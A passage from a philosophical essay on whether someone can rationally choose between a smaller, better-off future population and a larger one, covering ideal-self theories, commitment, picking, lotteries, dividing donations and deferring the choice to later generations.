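If Horne is right, the second premise is often true on theories that appeal to ideal selves. But the proposal may not help the woman to decide. Horne admits that it works only if the actual person would respond in a definite way to considering her ideal selves. One of the woman's ideal selves favours A and another favours B, and she may be as torn between them as she was between the futures. She would have more to consider, because each self comes with a plan for her whole life, and she might prefer one of the plans. But it would be strange to want 20 billion more people to exist because the ideal self who favours them has a nicer life.

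### Who has something to gain from more reflection

Even if reflection could lead a person without a preference to more than one answer, it may be too early for her to stop. In a reply to Carlsmith, Lukas Gloor argues that further reflection is worth most to people whose values are still undefined. People with firm convictions could lose something they care about, and he says they also have less to gain. In his view, the hope that different ways of reflecting will agree is attractive because people want to think as well as they can and find themselves drawn to certain goals, and those with firm convictions already have that.

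By this standard, the woman should keep thinking about A and B as long as there is a fair chance it will change anything. Her convictions about suffering, though, may be much firmer. Gloor suggests that people can choose a cautious kind of reflection, which fills in what is undefined and protects the convictions they don't want to risk. Carlsmith agrees that confident people have some reason to be cautious, but thinks very uncertain people might reasonably want to be cautious too.

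We can't always separate the two kinds of question. In any realistic version of A and B, some people would have terrible lives. If one person in a thousand did, there would be 10 million such people in A and 30 million in B. Someone with a firm enough conviction about suffering might find that it also settles the question of numbers, in which case she never needed to just decide.

Gloor also thinks it is a mistake to expect the right answers to stand out once a person has enough information. However much she learns, she may still have to make difficult judgment calls with no guarantee that she is making them properly. If he is right, she could wait forever for the answer to become obvious.

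### Whether the decision is arbitrary

The third premise is that neither decision is a mistake if no fact would settle the matter. Walden disagrees. He accepts that people sometimes have to invent their way out of a hard choice, but he thinks they also have to see what they choose as the right response, and he doubts that an act of will can make them see it that way.

Hortense didn't know whether to choose Tubby or the tuba. On Chang's view, she has to commit herself to one of them, and Walden asks how she is supposed to know which. She is as stuck as before if she needs to judge which commitment is right. If she can just pick a commitment, it is hard to see why she couldn't have just picked between Tubby and the tuba. Chang says that a commitment is neither determined by the given reasons nor arbitrary. But the question was whether people could have such a power, and Walden thinks Chang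 has named it without explaining how it works. Hortense would have to tell herself that she is going with Tubby because she committed herself to going, and that she made that commitment for no reason.

This overstates the problem a little. If the woman decides on A and someone asks her why, she can say that people there have lives twice as good. But she can't explain why this should count for more than 20 billion extra lives. On a view like Robert Nozick's, people assign weights to their reasons as they decide, so there was no correct weight for her to find. Presenting her decision as a discovery would then be dishonest, but she could admit that she had simply decided to weigh things this way.

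Sartre compared moral choice to art, and pointed out that nobody blames a painter for not following rules set in advance. Walden likes the comparison but thinks Sartre misunderstands how painters work. Painters keep judging whether the picture is working and change it if it isn't, rather than just putting down whatever comes to them. Walden proposes that people should use this sort of aesthetic judgment when practical reasoning can't settle a choice.

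The woman could similarly adopt A for a few months as the future she favours, and see how it fits with her views on family size, animals or space travel. If it kept clashing with things she cares about, she could try B instead. Somebody else might go through the same process and end up with the other future, so it wouldn't show that either of them had found the right answer. But it would be less arbitrary than a single act of will, because she would have tested her choice against her other values.

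Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how a choice can create values without being arbitrary, but he thinks these choices differ from picking between identical things because the person isn't indifferent. One of his readers asked why arbitrariness matters, since the desires and instincts that people start from are arbitrary anyway. The reader seems right about that, but people don't usually experience the desires they start with as optional, whereas the woman knows that she could have decided the other way.

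### Picking when the stakes are high

Picking arbitrarily between civilisations seems flippant, though it is fine for cans of soup. Walden thinks people may pick when their options are alike or the stakes are too low to merit much thought. Hortense once considered leaving the tuba for culinary school because she was hooked on cooking shows. A few minutes' thought would have put her off the idea, but she flipped a coin instead. Walden says she made this choice badly. He adds that the decision about Tubby differs only in being harder, which might excuse her for flipping a coin but wouldn't make it right.

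However, the culinary school question had an answer that Hortense hadn't bothered to look for, whereas the woman has already spent a long time looking. Walden himself says that high stakes call for a lot of deliberation *if* it can produce the right answer. Ullmann-Margalit also warns against thinking of picking as trivial. People pick when their preferences are symmetrical, which can happen even when a great deal is at stake. For example, a lifeboat captain who can reach only one of two sinking ships, each with ten strangers on board, has to pick if he knows of no difference between them. It would be terrible if he refused because the choice was too important.

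The captain can be fairly sure that more thought wouldn't help him, because there is nothing else to think about. The woman can't be as sure, since A and B differ in countless ways and she may not have considered the one that would sway her. People sometimes close their preference gaps with practice, even when choosing between gift cards. So if she has to act now, she can reasonably pick one, but she should treat her choice as provisional.

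Ullmann-Margalit also reports that some people told her that beyond a certain point it is wrong to be rational about big decisions, and that only a leap of intuition does justice to their weight. She had heard, too, that people are more slapdash about big decisions than about ordinary ones, though she wasn't sure whether to believe it. People could easily mistake such carelessness for a leap of intuition.

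### Other people's lives

Hortense is deciding about her own life. Ullmann-Margalit deliberately leaves out decisions people make in an official role that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. Anyone who could bring about A or B would be more like the statesman. Hortense can settle for herself how much love matters compared with music, but people who must live with someone else's decision can ask for a better explanation than "I decided". A will-based reason, as Chang describes it, is a reason for the person who made the commitment, and it doesn't give anyone else a reason to go along with it.

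Horne's proposal has the same problem. It allows Greenie to follow her eco-terrorist self, and Horne even imagines her thinking that this is what she has been looking for all along. The people she blows up are no better off because this self is fully informed and consistent. Horne compares the ideal self to a trustee, but this trustee looks after Greenie's interests, and no one looks after her victims' interests.

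A defender of deciding can reply that other people's claims come first, so the woman is free to decide only between options that wrong nobody. This rules out eco-terrorism, but it doesn't obviously rule out A or B, because the two futures would have almost no people in common. If A comes about, the people of B will never exist to complain, and if B comes about, its people will have lives well worth living that they could not have had in A. Some philosophers think it can be wrong to bring about the worse of two futures even if nobody is left with a complaint. But the woman can't use this view to choose, because she can't say which future is worse.

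People who are already alive, however, might be pressured to have fewer children if the goal is A, or asked to put up with more crowding if it is B. Many of them also have their own views about the far future. If the woman donates some of her own money or votes, she is only adding her share to everyone else's. But if she runs a government or a very large foundation, deciding by fiat would deny other people a say, and they could reasonably object even if they had no preference between A and B.

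People sometimes have to make hard choices on behalf of others. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities applies Chang's view to medical decisions, including disagreements about the treatment of children, where relieving suffering may conflict with supporting life. It recommends that people think hard and make an active choice instead of leaving the matter to chance, because this acknowledges how important the values are. That seems sensible in a hospital, where the doctors and parents know the child, have a recognised right to be involved, and will have to answer for what happens. Nobody who makes choices for the people of the year 3000 is in that position.

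### Whether the decision would last

Walden's other worry about commitment is that it might not hold. While Hortense is packing, she feels drawn to the tuba again. She can remind herself that she has committed to Tubby, but if an act of will created her reason to favor Tubby, another could presumably cancel it. A defender of Chang could compare commitments to promises, which people can't drop whenever they are tempted to. Walden agrees that being able to stop reopening a question is useful. But he thinks this matters most when the stakes are low, because when they are high, it can be worth releasing ourselves from a commitment to get the decision right.

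Horne points out that once a person has committed herself and started to act on it, her ideal selves have to take account of what she has already invested and what she would give up by switching. The option she turned down is no longer available on the same terms. This helps Hortense once she has left home and sold her tuba, but it won't do much for someone who has decided on A, because she has probably invested nothing and could switch to B next week without giving anything up.

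A decision about the year 3000 would also have to outlast the person who made it. If each of the 39 or so generations before then had a 95 per cent chance of sticking to the decision, the chance that all of them did would be only about 14 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be about 68 per cent. Later generations might keep to the decision if they saw good reasons for it, but they would have little reason to respect an act of will by somebody dead for centuries.

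### Drawing lots, dividing resources, or leaving it to later people

Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists picking, randomising, deferring and judging as four things people can do when their reasons don't single out an option, and says that each may be appropriate in different circumstances. For someone who can't rank A and B, tossing a coin has a clear advantage over picking because it avoids the influences that people don't notice when they pick. Companies pay for prominent shelf space because of these influences, and a woman who thinks she is picking freely may take A because she read about it first.

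She would still have to choose the odds. A fair coin gives each future an equal chance. If she gave each possible *person* an equal chance instead, B would get 30 tickets for every 10 that A got, and would win three times out of four. To choose between these lotteries, she has to decide whether the number of people matters, which she was hoping to avoid. She should also toss only once, because if she tossed again for every related decision, she could end up undoing her own work.

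Dividing her resources avoids committing them all to one side. With $2,000 to give away, she could give $1,000 to a group working towards A and $1,000 to a group working towards B. This makes sense if both groups can succeed, for instance because humanity lives on two planets and can have a small, prosperous population on one and a large population on the other. On a single planet, one group might spend her money encouraging smaller families while the other spent it encouraging larger ones, and she would have done more good by giving to neither.

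A compromise between the futures could be better than a compromise between the donations. Suppose a future halfway between A and B is possible, with 20 billion people at level 45. Its total welfare is 900 billion units, the same as B's, and its average is 50% higher. If she cares only about total and average welfare, she should prefer this future to B, however she weighs the two. She still might not be able to rank it against A, but she would no longer need to consider B. Such a compromise may not be possible, but it is worth looking for one before tossing a coin.

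She could also leave the choice to people born later, who will know more about what A and B would be like and will be closer to the results. Ullmann-Margalit recommends something similar for personal decisions. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic offered a job in a country she has never visited can teach there for a term first. Each step is small and reversible, so the big decision may turn into an ordinary one. Population size suits this approach fairly well. At a growth rate of 1 per cent a year, 10 billion people would become 30 billion in about 110 years, so a civilisation that had kept its numbers low could still choose to grow later.

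Leaving the choice to later people has drawbacks. *Decisions about Decisions* (2023) points out that some ways of handling a decision are easy for the person who faces it now because they put a heavy burden on whoever finally has to make it. Later people may be no better at ranking A and B than she is. They may also have more leisure and fewer urgent problems, which could give them different values from people who had to deal with poverty and disease. And if every generation leaves the choice to the next, humanity will drift into one future or the other.

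They will also have grown up in whatever world we leave them. If the population had been rising towards 30 billion for centuries, the people deciding whether to let it continue would be used to crowds, and many of them would know they wouldn't have been born if their ancestors had chosen A.
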